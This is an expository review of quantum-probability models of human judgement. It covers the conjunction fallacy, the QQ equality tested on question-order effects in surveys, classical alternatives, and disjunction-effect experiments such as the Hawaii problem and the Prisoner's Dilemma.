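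Busemeyer and colleagues argue that the interference term should be negative for Linda because the story makes her an unlikely bank teller. This is reasonable, but it comes close to assuming what the model is supposed to explain. The model also needs a negative term when people judge "death by homicide" less likely than a version that spells out homicide by a stranger or by an acquaintance, but a positive term when they judge "death from disease" more likely than "death from pneumonia or other diseases". It can describe both results, but its general rules do not determine the sign in advance.

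### Why compatible questions cannot produce the fallacy

Write F, N and B for the projections onto "feminist", "not feminist" and "bank teller", and ψ for the state vector. BFψ means that F acts first and B second. The proof takes four steps:

1. Since ψ = Fψ + Nψ, the projection onto "bank teller" is Bψ = BFψ + BNψ.
2. The interference term is twice the real part of the inner product of BNψ and BFψ. This inner product equals ⟨ψ|NBF|ψ⟩, because projecting onto "bank teller" twice has the same effect as doing it once.
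3. If the questions are compatible, the order of B and F makes no difference, so NBF = NFB. But NF = 0, since projecting onto "feminist" and then onto "not feminist" leaves nothing. The interference term is therefore zero.
4. The probability of "bank teller" is now the sum of the two paths. Neither can be negative, so the sum is at least as large as the path through "feminist", which is the conjunction.

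The same argument rules out the corresponding error for "or". Incompatibility makes a fallacy possible, but whether one occurs depends on the angles.

### What the model allows and forbids

The model calculates the probability of an "or" statement by subtracting the probability that both parts are false from 1. The judge also considers the likelier denial first, which here is "not a bank teller". In the two-dimensional example, "not a bank teller" has probability 0.90, and "not a feminist" then has probability 0.418. This gives 0.376 for "neither" and 0.624 for "feminist or bank teller". That is lower than the 0.862 for "feminist" alone, so the same angles produce both the conjunction and disjunction fallacies.

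Busemeyer and colleagues compare the model with average judgements that Morier and Borgida published in 1984, each from 64 observations. They use only the order of the four averages, but the example's numbers can be set beside them:

| Statement about Linda | Observed average | Two-dimensional example |
|---|---|---|
| Feminist | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Feminist or bank teller | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Feminist and bank teller | 0.36 | 0.36 |
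| Bank teller | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The order is right and three of the numbers are close, but the one for "bank teller" is far too low. Small adjustments to the angles do not help. With real coordinates, matching 0.83 and 0.36 exactly would put "bank teller" at either 0.08 or 0.83. Complex coordinates can bring it to 0.26, but the disjunction then rises to 0.68.

Some of the model's predictions hold for any angles and any number of dimensions. The fallacy can occur only if "feminist" makes "bank teller" more probable, as it does in the example, where the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.418. Fisk reported in 2002 that conjunction errors are generally more common when one statement makes the other more probable. The model also doesn't allow the conjunction to be more probable than the likelier statement, so large errors require one likely statement and one unlikely one. Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen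 found this pattern in 1991. When the two statements averaged 0.77 and 0.23, the conjunction got 0.38, but when they averaged 0.76 and 0.69, it got 0.67, which is not an error.

A simple average of the two probabilities would also explain much of this. The evidence against averaging comes from cases where the truth of one statement affects how likely the other is. Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos (2018), in *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'*, describe one about a college applicant called Joe. People thought Joe was more likely to be accepted by both Harvard and Princeton than to be rejected by Oklahoma and accepted by Princeton. But they thought he was more likely to be rejected by both Oklahoma and Texas than to be accepted by Harvard and rejected by Texas. An averaging rule cannot produce this reversal, because it gives each outcome the same value whatever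 it is paired with. Both the quantum model and classical probability can produce it, so the case doesn't favour quantum theory over classical probability.

The model's most vulnerable prediction is that a conjunction can never seem likelier than *both* of its parts. Busemeyer and colleagues describe such double errors as infrequent and suggest that random error could easily cause them when all the ratings are high. (Some psychologists think random error explains the ordinary fallacy as well.) But they also cite a study in which double errors were about as common as no error for pairs of likely statements, though they note that double errors made up less than half of the answers and did not show up in averages. Hampton (2013), in *Quantum probability and conceptual combination in conjunctions*, raises the same problem with the guppy puzzle, which two successive projections cannot reproduce.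 The Brussels group's interference term can reproduce it because the term acts on the combination itself.

### Why two dimensions are too few

If each answer is represented by a single line, the probability of moving from one answer to another depends only on the angle between them, which is the same in both directions. In the example, the probability of "bank teller" given "feminist" and the probability of "feminist" given "bank teller" are therefore both 0.418. We wouldn't expect such probabilities to be equal in general. A dog, for example, is much less likely to be a poodle than a poodle is to be a dog.

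Representing "feminist" as a single line also discards too much information. Whoever the story is about, a judge who concludes "feminist" ends up on the same line and must then give "bank teller" the same probability. In a space with more dimensions, "feminist" can be a plane or a larger subspace, and a judge who projects onto it keeps the details of the story that are consistent with feminism. Compatible questions also need the extra dimensions. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, note that recent work tends to favour these larger models. They also tested whether people show the order effects that every version requires, and their results went against the model.

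### The Russian interpreter

In *Why quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy*, a commentary on Pothos and Busemeyer's article, Tentori and Crupi (2013) objected that the data contradict the model in some cases and barely test it in others. One contradiction was double errors, and the other came from four experiments they ran with Selena Russo, published the same year.

In one experiment, people read that K. is a Russian woman and chose which of three statements was most probable: that K. lives in New York, that she lives in New York and is an interpreter, or that she lives in New York and is not an interpreter. Choosing either of the last two is a conjunction fallacy. Of the people who committed it, 70% chose the statement that she is an interpreter, even though most participants thought that a Russian woman in New York was more likely not to be one.

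Tentori, Crupi and Russo favoured a rival explanation based on inductive confirmation, which Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori had already developed in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy* (2007). Evidence confirms a statement when it makes the statement more probable. On this account, people who commit the fallacy confuse how strongly the evidence supports the added detail with how probable the detail is. For example, being Russian makes a New Yorker much more likely to be an interpreter, even though most Russian women in New York are not interpreters.

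A thought experiment about Linda brings out the difference. She almost certainly owns black shoes, more certainly than she is a feminist. But her description does nothing to suggest black shoes, because almost all women own them. Tentori, Crupi and Russo expected people to find "bank teller and feminist" likelier than "bank teller and owns black shoes", and built their experiments on the same contrast. Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory*, summarise the materials:

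| Experiment | Evidence | Shared statement | Better-confirmed addition | More probable addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russian woman | Lives in New York | Is an interpreter | Is not an interpreter |
| 2 | Degree in violin | Is a mountain climber | Gives music lessons | Owns an umbrella |
| 3 and 4 | None | Is American | Is overweight | Owns an umbrella |

The last two experiments had no story, so the shared statement served as the evidence. For example, being American makes someone more likely to be overweight. The researchers measured how probable people thought each addition was, how strongly they thought the evidence supported it, and how often it led to the fallacy. The addition with stronger support from the evidence consistently produced more fallacies than the more probable one. This is good evidence that the probability of the added detail does not drive the error, which is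 a problem for averaging as well as for the quantum model.

Tentori and Crupi made a general argument from this result. They said one can prove that if people think a Russian woman is probably not an interpreter, and think the same of a Russian woman in New York, then the quantum model must make "New York and an interpreter" no more probable than "New York and not an interpreter". But people chose "New York and an interpreter" as the more probable of the two.

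Tentori and Crupi also object that the modeller has too much freedom even where the model fits. In the two-dimensional example, if the state vector is 5° from "feminist", on the side away from "bank teller", then "feminist" gets 0.99, the conjunction 0.41 and "bank teller" 0.33, so the model produces the fallacy. If the vector moves 10°, to the other side of the "feminist" line, "feminist" and the conjunction keep the same values, but "bank teller" rises to 0.50 and the fallacy disappears. Tentori and Crupi make the same point with a question about whether a random Scandinavian has blond hair and blue eyes, where two sensible-looking placements of the vectors give opposite answers. They argue that unless some independent measurement fixes the vectors, the model accommodates the fallacy without predicting it.

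### The reply in four dimensions

Busemeyer and colleagues replied in 2015 that the supposed proof holds only in two dimensions, and they built four-dimensional models that reproduce the results. In the one for Linda, black shoes and bank telling are compatible, because everyone knows about shoes and jobs together. Their four combinations form the four perpendicular directions, and the state vector's coordinates are:

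- 0.239 for shoes and bank teller
- 0.956 for shoes and not a bank teller
- 0.120 for no shoes and bank teller
- 0.120 for neither

Feminism is incompatible with bank telling, and the modeller reaches it by rotating the directions through 54°. The other examples use the same method with different vectors and angles. The resulting probabilities are:

| Example | Shared statement alone | With better-confirmed addition | With more probable addition |
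|---|---|---|---|
| Linda, bank teller | 0.07 | 0.29 (feminist) | 0.06 (black shoes) |
| Violinist, mountain climber | 0.05 | 0.06 (music lessons) | 0.04 (umbrella) |
| American | 0.011 | 0.15 (overweight) | 0.010 (umbrella) |
| Russian woman, New York | 0.05 | 0.20 (interpreter) | 0.06 (not an interpreter) |

In the first three rows, the better-confirmed addition is incompatible with the shared statement and can therefore produce a fallacy, whereas the more probable addition is compatible with it and cannot. Busemeyer and colleagues call this the essential reason in all four cases, but it does not fit the case of the Russian woman. "Interpreter" and "not an interpreter" answer the same question, so both are incompatible with living in New York, and both conjunctions come out above 0.05. The large gap between them depends entirely on the choice of vectors.

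The reply does rebut the proof. Its vectors give "interpreter" a probability of 0.40 for a Russian woman and 0.45 for a Russian woman in New York. Both figures are below one half, as Tentori and Crupi required, yet the interpreter conjunction still has the higher probability, 0.20 against 0.06. So the experiments do not show that the quantum model is false.

The value 0.40 is a strange belief to attribute to anyone, since Tentori and Crupi had taken it as obvious that only a tiny fraction of Russian women are interpreters. The American example is even stranger. Its probabilities are 0.16 for "overweight" and 0.15 for "overweight and American", so a judge who has just concluded that someone is overweight is about 90% sure that the person is American. Yet the participants were Italian students, and the model's initial probability that a person is American is only about 1%.

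Smaller numbers could probably be found for the interpreter, but the model would still produce the interpreter fallacy only if people think a Russian woman is more likely to be an interpreter than to live in New York, because the conjunction cannot exceed its likelier part. This restriction, which Tentori and Crupi had also pointed out, does not depend on the number of dimensions. Asking people for both probabilities would be an easy way to check whether they think this, but the experiments did not collect them.

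The model's consistency comes largely from its free parameters. Each example has three free numbers in the state vector and up to two angles, and the modeller also decides which questions are compatible. The data for each example amount to little more than three comparisons: which addition is more probable, which is better confirmed and which produces more fallacies. Busemeyer and colleagues call their parameters "somewhat arbitrary" and accept that one could call the account of the fallacy "somewhat post hoc", since the theory did not specify in advance that feminism and bank telling are incompatible. They also point out that their model gives a number for every probability, whereas the confirmation account predicts only when fallacies should occur. But those numbers count in the model's favour only when someone compares them with data, and these examples had no numerical data for comparison.

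Modellers are especially free to choose which questions count as incompatible. People commit the fallacy about as often with unrelated statements, such as "Linda is a feminist and Bill plays jazz", as with related ones. Busemeyer and colleagues explained this by saying that the judge knows nothing about how often feminist women and jazz-playing men occur together, so the questions are incompatible. But the 2015 reply treats questions about mountain climbers and umbrellas as compatible, and it seems unlikely that people have thought much about those either.

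Busemeyer and colleagues propose to settle the matter by manipulating compatibility. If people see the possibilities laid out in a two-way table or as nested sets, they should form a joint picture of both questions, and the fallacy should disappear. Several experiments have found such displays very effective at removing it. The quantum model predicts this, but so does any theory in which people commit the fallacy because they fail to picture one set inside another. The fallacy's disappearance would count against the confirmation account only if people still thought the evidence supported the added detail just as strongly after seeing the display, so an experiment would have to measure that as well.

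## Do people show the order effects that these models require?

The quantum account of Linda depends on incompatible questions, and answers to incompatible questions should change when the questions swap places. Pollsters have long known that order can matter. In September 1997 Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton, then president, was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore, his vice-president, was. Half of them heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, analysed the people who said yes or no to both:

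| Answers | Clinton question first (447 people) | Gore question first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 219 (49.0%) | 243 (56.3%) |
| Yes to Clinton only | 20 (4.5%) | 11 (2.5%) |
| Yes to Gore only | 79 (17.7%) | 86 (19.9%) |
| No to both | 129 (28.9%) | 92 (21.3%) |
| Different answers in total | 99 (22.1%) | 97 (22.5%) |

When the question about Clinton came first, 53% of people said yes to it, compared with 59% when it came second. For Gore, the share fell from 76% when his question came first to 67% when it came second, so the gap between the two men shrank from 23 points to 8. But the share of people who gave different answers to the two questions barely changed with the order. Quantum models of the projection type predict that this share will be the same in both orders, a prediction called the QQ equality (for "quantum question").

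### Deriving the equality

Let A and B be the projections onto "yes" for two questions, so that 1 − A and 1 − B are the projections onto "no". The proof again uses the fact that projecting twice onto the same answer is the same as projecting once.

1. If A comes first, "yes, then no" has probability ⟨ψ|A(1 − B)A|ψ⟩ and "no, then yes" has probability ⟨ψ|(1 − A)B(1 − A)|ψ⟩.
2. Multiplying out the operators gives A − ABA for the first sequence and B − AB − BA + ABA for the second.
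3. The ABA terms cancel in the sum, which leaves A + B − AB − BA.
4. Swapping A and B does not change this expression, so the chance of giving different answers is the same in both orders.

The equality holds for any state vector, angles and number of dimensions, so the modeller cannot change the prediction by adjusting parameters. It also holds when averaged over people with different beliefs, as long as the two groups are alike at the start. The earlier example of the happy stranger satisfies it, since the probabilities of the two mixed pairs of answers add up to 0.50 in both orders: 0.49 + 0.01 with the employment question first and 0.18 + 0.32 with the happiness question first.

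The equality still allows considerable order effects. A change of order can move people between "no to both" and "yes to both", or between the two mixed pairs, but it cannot change the total number who give mixed answers. In the Gallup poll, putting Gore first raised "yes to both" by 7.3 percentage points and lowered "no to both" by 7.6.

The two totals differ by 0.3 percentage points. With samples of this size, chance alone would typically make them differ by almost three points, so the match is closer than we would expect even if the model were correct.

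The proof assumes that only the first answer changes the state between the two questions. A poll about two baseball players banned from the sport's Hall of Fame, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, broke this condition because the interviewer read background on each man just before asking about him. When Rose came first, 34% of people gave different answers about the two men, compared with 19% when Jackson came first, a gap far too large to be chance. Wang and Busemeyer say their model predicts this failure. Because the proof does not apply to this poll, the result does not count against the model, but it cannot count as evidence for the model either.

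### Seventy national surveys

A year later, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) reported a much larger test in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, using 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and two laboratory experiments. They chose four of the surveys because earlier research had found order effects in them. The other 66 were all the surveys available from the Pew polling organisation over the previous decade that varied the order of two questions, so nobody could have selected them for fitting the equality.

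Across these 66 surveys, the order effects were larger than chance would produce (p = 0.0004), but there was no sign of a departure from the QQ equality (p = 0.4625). A p-value is the probability of seeing deviations at least as large as those observed if there were no real deviation.

A survey with no order effect satisfies the equality trivially, and many of these surveys had little or none, so the informative cases are those where order made a real difference. Costello and Watts reprint the relevant plots in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*. For each of the 72 studies, Wang and colleagues added up how much the two "same answer" cells changed, did the same for the two "different answer" cells, and took the larger total as the size of the order effect. The order effect was 0.15 for Clinton and Gore, and it exceeded 0.10 in only 17 studies. In those 17, the departure from the equality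 stayed small even as the order effect grew. The changes in the two cells of a pair also tended to offset each other, with a correlation of −0.82, or −0.73 without the two most extreme studies.

This is the best evidence for any quantum model of judgement, because the researchers derived the equality before they looked at the surveys and had nothing they could adjust to make it hold.

### Can a classical model do the same?

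A simple classical model, in which a question only reveals an opinion the person already holds, predicts no order effects. Wang and Busemeyer point out that a Bayesian model can produce them by treating "A came first" as a further event with its own probabilities, but it then allows any pattern of order effects. They also say that Markov models, in which an answer can change the person's state by classical rules, do not generally satisfy the equality. They concluded that the surveys favour quantum probability, and in 2014 Wang and colleagues invited others to find an alternative.

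In *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018) answered with a class of "repeat-choice" models, which satisfy the equality and fit the surveys about as well as the quantum model. In the simplest of these models, everyone has a fixed opinion on each question. On the second question, they repeat their first answer with probability *r* and otherwise give their real opinion.

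People can then give different answers to the two questions only if they do not repeat themselves and their two opinions differ. If D is the share of people whose opinions differ, the share who give different answers is (1 − r) × D whichever question comes first, so the QQ equality holds. Order still matters because people who repeat themselves answer both questions with their opinion on the first. The share saying yes to both is therefore higher by r × (P(A) − P(B)) when A comes first than when B does, and the share saying no to both is lower by the same amount.

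Setting *r* to one third gives Clinton 61% and Gore 69% when their questions come second, close to the observed 59% and 67%.

This version is too simple to explain every survey, because it can only bring the two answers closer together. In a Gallup poll of March 1995 about two Republican politicians, 48% called Newt Gingrich honest when his question came first and 41% when it came second. For Bob Dole, the figure rose from 69% when his question came first to 71% when it came second, so the gap between the two men widened. Wang and colleagues had already raised this kind of objection in 2014, when they considered a repetition model and noted that the constraints needed for the equality might stop a classical model from producing the right order effects. Kellen and colleagues' class of models is an answer to that objection.

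Costello and Watts propose another classical mechanism, based on memory. On their account, people judge how likely a statement is by sampling memories and counting how many fit it. The memories that someone has just counted as B are still active, so they are more likely to enter the sample for A. If *s* is the strength of this priming and we ignore random errors of counting, a yes to A becomes more likely by

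s × (P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)).

The expression in brackets is positive if A and B tend to go together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Costello and Watts then derive equal and opposite changes for "yes to both" and "no to both", as the QQ equality requires.

Their derivation depends on the unstated condition that answering yes to the first question primes memories that fit B, and answering no primes memories that do not. If the question primed memories of B regardless of the answer, "yes to both" and "no to both" would change in the same direction and the equality would fail. The condition is plausible, but it changes the formula for how often people say yes to A, and Costello and Watts use that formula to make a further prediction.

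That prediction concerns the direction of the order effect, which the quantum model does not fix in advance. Using the same 72 studies, they found a correlation of 0.41 between the order effect and their measure of how strongly A and B go together. The correlation was 0.71 in the 17 studies with large order effects. Some of this correlation is built in, because both quantities use two of the same observed figures: the share of people who say yes to A when it comes first, and the share who say yes to both when B comes first. Sampling error in either figure would push both quantities in the same direction.

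The classical models were built after the pattern was known, which is a disadvantage, but they show that the pattern is not peculiar to quantum theory. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026), which applies the test to language models instead of people, therefore treats a pass as compatible with both projection models and symmetric classical repetition, in which people repeat themselves equally often in both orders. If Clinton's question made people repeat their answer more often than Gore's did, the repetition model would violate the equality, whereas a projection model always satisfies it.

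### A stricter test for the simplest models

The two-dimensional models make a stronger prediction. As in the Linda example, the probability of moving from one answer to another depends only on the angle between their lines, so it is the same in both directions. If the "yes" lines of two questions meet at an angle θ, a person who says yes to either question will then say yes to the other with probability cos² θ. Each "no" line is perpendicular to its "yes" line, so the two "no" lines also meet at θ, and a person who says no to either question will then say no to the other with the same probability.

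Boyer-Kassem and colleagues call the resulting conditions the grand reciprocity equations. An experiment with two orders yields eight conditional probabilities. Under the model, four of them must equal cos² θ and the other four 1 − cos² θ, so a single number has to fit all eight.

The Clinton and Gore poll fails this test badly, because the following four percentages should be equal. Of the people who said yes to Clinton first, 92% then said yes to Gore, but only 74% of those who said yes to Gore first then said yes to Clinton. Of those who said no to Clinton first, 62% then said no to Gore, while 89% of those who said no to Gore first then said no to Clinton.

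So the results of one poll can satisfy the QQ equality almost perfectly and still rule out the simplest model that predicts it. Models with larger subspaces don't have to satisfy the reciprocity equations, but the QQ equality still applies to them.

### Linda, Bill, Mr F. and K.

The surveys were about politicians, race and similar topics, whereas experiments on the conjunction fallacy use descriptions of people like Linda. Nobody had asked the two Linda questions in both orders, so Boyer-Kassem and colleagues did. They reasoned that someone who answers "Is Linda a feminist?" and then "Is Linda a bank teller?" explicitly goes through the same steps that, in the quantum model, people go through in their heads when they judge how likely she is to be both.

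They used four stories that earlier studies had found to produce the fallacy, all in French:

- Linda: is she a bank teller, and is she a feminist?
- Bill, who is intelligent but unimaginative and lifeless: is he an accountant, and does he play jazz as a hobby?
- Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of French men: is he over 55, and has he had a heart attack?
- K., the Russian woman: does she live in New York, and is she an interpreter?

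In the first of three experiments, 496 unpaid students in Nice and Tours answered the questions about Mr F. and Bill on paper. In the second, 302 students in Montpellier answered all four pairs on computers and received 5 or 9 euros for turning up. In the third, 354 unpaid students in Nice answered only the Linda questions, also on computers. The experiments included seven tasks in total, and each student saw a given pair of questions in only one order.

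The following percentages come from published counts. The second column shows results when the questions were asked in the order listed in the left-hand column, and the third shows results for the reverse order. The last two columns compare the percentage who said yes to the less likely statement when it was asked first with the percentage who said yes to both statements when the likelier one was asked first.

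| Task | Different answers | Different answers, reverse order | Order effect, as the researchers judged it | Yes to the less likely statement | Yes to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr F. (over 55, heart attack), paper | 31% | 30% | Found | 25% | 11% |
| Bill (accountant, jazz), paper | 60% | 69% | Unclear | 19% | 10% |
| K. (New York, interpreter), paid | 19% | 22% | Negligible | 17% | 7% |
| Mr F. (over 55, heart attack), paid | 28% | 32% | Negligible | 16% | 10% |
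| Bill (accountant, jazz), paid | 61% | 61% | Unclear | 21% | 6% |
| Linda (bank teller, feminist), paid | 68% | 55% | Unclear | 1% | 3% |
| Linda (bank teller, feminist), unpaid | 55% | 35% | Found | 8% | 3% |

The reciprocity equations failed in all seven tasks, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. In the unpaid Linda task, the four figures that should have been equal were 0.54, 0.08, 0.44 and 0.94. These results rule out models that represent each yes-or-no answer by a single line, which the same researchers had already found inadequate for ordinary question orders.

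The QQ equality failed in the unpaid Linda task. When the bank-teller question came first, 6 students said yes then no and 86 said no then yes, so 92 of 167 (55%) gave different answers to the two questions. When the feminist question came first, 57 said yes then no and 8 said no then yes, a total of 65 of 187 (35%). If the equality held, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 8,000 tries. The researchers multiplied their p-values by seven to correct for running seven tests, and the equality still failed in this task alone. Without the correction, it also fails in the paid Linda task and the paper version of Bill.

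Most of the gap comes from the feminist question. Among the unpaid students, 33% called Linda a feminist when that question came first, and 56% did when it followed the bank-teller question. Perhaps students who had just said no wanted to say yes to something. Among the paid students, 56% called her a feminist when that question came first. Such a large difference between two groups of French students suggests that the setting matters a good deal, so it would be worth repeating the unpaid task before relying heavily on its result.

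The evidence for calling the order effect "negligible" in two of the tasks is weaker. The researchers called an effect negligible only if its entire 90% confidence interval lay within ten percentage points of zero. But their formula uses the 90th percentile of the normal curve, while a 90% interval requires the 95th. With the usual interval, the counts are consistent with an effect of up to 11 points in the task about K. living in New York and up to 12 in the task about Mr F.'s heart attack, so neither task meets the researchers' own standard. The Mr F. task had also shown an order effect in the paper version.

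A more direct comparison needs no such threshold. The quantum model produces the fallacy only if people say yes to both "feminist" and then "bank teller" more often than they say yes to "bank teller" when it is asked first. In the unpaid task the reverse happened: 5 of 187 students (3%) said yes to both, while 13 of 167 (8%) said yes to "bank teller" when it was asked first. In the paid task the counts were 4 of 147 and 2 of 155, a difference in the required direction, but they are too small to support a conclusion. In the five tasks about other people, students also said yes to both questions less often than they said yes to the less likely statement when it was asked first. For example, 19% of the students who answered on paper said that Bill played jazz when that question came first, but only 10% said first that he was an accountant and then that he played jazz.

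For the fallacy to occur, the model also requires people to say yes to "bank teller" more often after the feminist question than before it, by at least the size of the fallacy. This is because everyone who says yes to "feminist" and then to "bank teller" is among those who say yes to "bank teller" as a second question. In the unpaid task, the share saying yes to "bank teller" fell from 7.8% when it was asked first to 7.0% when it was asked second.

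Boyer-Kassem and colleagues concluded that the quantum account fails as a general explanation of the conjunction fallacy, as does any other account that relies on an order effect between the two questions. They left open the possibility that the quantum account works for some stories.

### Is answering a question the same as estimating a probability?

The most important reply is that these students never estimated a probability. Someone who thinks there is a 36% chance that Linda is a feminist bank teller, and a 26% chance that she is a bank teller, may well answer no to both questions. Counting yes answers would then miss the fallacy. *Towards a new quantum cognition model* (2016) defends single-line models by distinguishing decisions from probability judgements. It accepts that the reciprocity equations fail for the share of people who give an answer, but argues that this refutes only a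 quantum model of decisions. A quantum model of the probabilities people have in mind could still be correct, though perhaps only for quick judgements or closely related events.

Costello and Watts also stress that researchers use the quantum formula for two different things. In the surveys, 0.53 is the share of people who call Clinton honest, and nobody need believe that he is 53% likely to be honest. In the Linda model, 0.36 is the probability an average person assigns. We can reasonably expect the share of people who agree with a statement to rise and fall with the average probability people give it, but the two need not be equal.

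Because of this distinction between shares of answers and estimates, the 2016 counts are not evidence against the Linda model. But the success of the QQ equality in national surveys also concerns shares of answers, so it cannot support a model of estimates. Supporters had not made this distinction. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues quote a 2015 review by Bruza, Wang and Busemeyer, which lists order effects "foremost" among the new predictions of the model behind the conjunction fallacy.

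Order effects in estimates need a separate test, which James Yearsley and Jennifer Trueblood ran during the 2016 American primaries. People learned whether a candidate had won or lost each of two state primaries, in one order or the other, and estimated the candidate's chance of winning the party's nomination. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Disentangling our inner Schrödinger*, people thought a candidate with one win and one loss was more likely to be nominated if they heard about the win last. People also committed the conjunction fallacy in nearly every case. Costello and Watts add that a version of the QQ equality held on average, with the estimates after two wins and after two losses adding up to the same total in both orders.

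So order effects, the fallacy and the equality can all appear together in estimates, as the quantum model requires. But Yearsley and Trueblood varied the order in which people received news, whereas the Linda model requires an effect of the order in which people consider two questions about the same description. Researchers have also long known that people tend to give the latest news more weight, and there are ordinary explanations for this. In an estimate-based version of the 2016 experiments, people would estimate how likely Linda is to be a bank teller either before or after estimating how likely she is to be a feminist.

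Research on order effects has since moved into more practical areas. For example, *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) studies them in legal judgements by a sample of the general population. Supporters still count the QQ equality as a success. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* describes it as corroborated in tasks that involve attitudes, perception and memory.

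The unpaid Linda task remains an exception, though some quantum models can accommodate it. These models replace projections with more general instruments, which are rules that give both the probability of an answer and the state after that answer. Instruments can violate the equality, so *Auditing Question-Order Effects* says that a failed test rejects only the standard projection model. But a supporter who uses instruments to explain the Linda result can no longer claim that quantum theory predicts the equality for every pair of questions.

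## Does leaving a question open change the next judgement?

Researchers can look for incompatibility by swapping the order of two questions or by leaving the first one out. In the second test, they measure answers to question B among people who have settled question A, add up the results across the possible answers to A, and compare the total with answers to B among people who have not settled A. By the law of total probability the two figures should match, but they did not for the happy stranger.

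### The Hawaii problem

Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir published the best-known version of this test in 1992. People imagined that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a very cheap Christmas holiday in Hawaii, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open for two more days. Some read that they had passed, some that they had failed, and some that they would get the result only after the offer expired. Aerts reports that 54% bought the holiday after passing, 57% after failing and 32% when they did not know. The 32% is lower than any weighted average of 54% and 57%, a pattern psychologists call the disjunction effect.

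Aerts fits these figures with the three-dimensional model used earlier for the pencil eraser. "Passed" and "failed" replace the two concepts, "buy" replaces "member", and a superposition represents not knowing the result. The average of the two known cases is 0.555, and the interference term is 0.4447 × cos φ. Setting φ to 121.9° makes this term −0.235, which gives 0.555 − 0.235 = 0.32. The model fits this one number by adjusting one angle, and it could have fitted any share from 11% to 100% in the same way.

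Aerts argues that the trip appeals to people only once they know their exam result, whatever it is. He suggests that if the offer were a free sauna weekend, more people might say yes without knowing. This is sensible psychology, but it comes from thinking about exams and saunas rather than from the formula, which would fit whether more or fewer people said yes.

The $5 option also allows a more ordinary explanation. Someone who wants the holiday only as a celebration, or only as a consolation, should pay the $5 and wait. The 54% and the 57% may be largely different people. As few as 11% might want the trip either way, and only they have a good reason to buy at once, so the 32% is compatible with everyone choosing sensibly. The law of total probability applies to how many people buy in the end, but the 32% leaves out those who waited and bought later.

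Shafir and Tversky's other well-known test has no such option. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players defected on 97% of trials after hearing that the opponent had defected, 84% after hearing that the opponent had cooperated, and 63% when they heard nothing (Nasu and Maruyama, 2026, *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*). If 97% and 84% would defect in the two cases, at least 81% would defect in both. Under Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, someone who would make the same choice either way should also make it without knowing, so at least 81% should have defected when they heard nothing.

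Interference is too weak to explain this result. In the standard projection model, a player who hasn't been told the opponent's move is in a superposition of a "defected" state and a "cooperated" state, which on their own lead to cooperation with probability 0.03 and 0.16. If "defected" has weight p, the projections of the two components onto "cooperate" have lengths √(0.03p) and √(0.16(1 − p)). Even when they point the same way, their sum is never longer than √0.19. The probability of cooperation is the square of that length, so the model allows at most 19% cooperation. The observed figure was 37%, which a quantum model can reach only by changing something else between the conditions.

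In 2021 Ziano and colleagues replicated the Hawaii result with online participants. They also repeated a problem about gambling, and FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the overall outcome as mixed. For Hawaii, Cramér's V was 0.22 in the original and 0.30 in the replication, where 0 means people's choices do not depend on the version they read and 1 means they depend on it completely.

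The gambling result did not replicate. People imagined that they had just played a gamble with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100, and could play again. In the original study, most people chose to play again whether they had won or lost, but most declined when they did not know the outcome. The problem that did replicate gave people the option of waiting, which makes it weaker evidence for the quantum account. Pothos and Busemeyer cite four further studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the latest from 2020.

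### Friend or foe?

In all these problems the experimenter answers the first question by giving people new information. A cleaner test has people answer it themselves. Townsend and colleagues introduced such a task in 2000, in *Exploring the relations between categorization and decision making*. Participants see a face, say which of two groups it belongs to, and decide whether to attack or withdraw. On other trials they see a face and make the decision without categorizing it first. The responses of a quarter of the 138 participants violated the law of total probability by a statistically significant amount.

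Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2009) then tested 26 people in *Empirical comparison of Markov and quantum models of decision making*. When a face looked hostile, people attacked it 69% of the time if they went straight to the decision. If they categorised it first, they attacked 60% of the time overall, and even when they had called it hostile, they attacked only 64% of the time.

In *Interference effects of categorization on decision making*, Wang and Busemeyer (2016) ran three larger experiments with 721 students. The students imagined visiting a planet with two peoples, the mostly friendly Adoks and the mostly hostile Lorks. In the usual version, 60% of narrow faces were Lorks and 60% of wide faces were Adoks. Attacking a Lork paid off 70% of the time, as did withdrawing from an Adok. Attacking a narrow face therefore paid off with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. Guessing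 the face's group gave the student no new information, so it should not have affected the decision.

The second and third experiments added trials in which the computer revealed the group before the decision. The table gives the interference effect, which is the attack rate when the category is left open minus the total attack rate when it is settled.

| Experiment | People | Chance that the right action pays | Likely hostile face: own guess | Likely hostile face: told | Likely friendly face: own guess | Likely friendly face: told |
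|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 26 | 70% | +0.09 | – | +0.01 | – |
| 2016, first | 169 | 70% | +0.04 | – | +0.01 | – |
| 2016, second | 286 | 70% | +0.04 | +0.03 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| 2016, third | 129 | 60% | +0.03 | +0.06 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 2016, third | 137 | 80% | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.07 |

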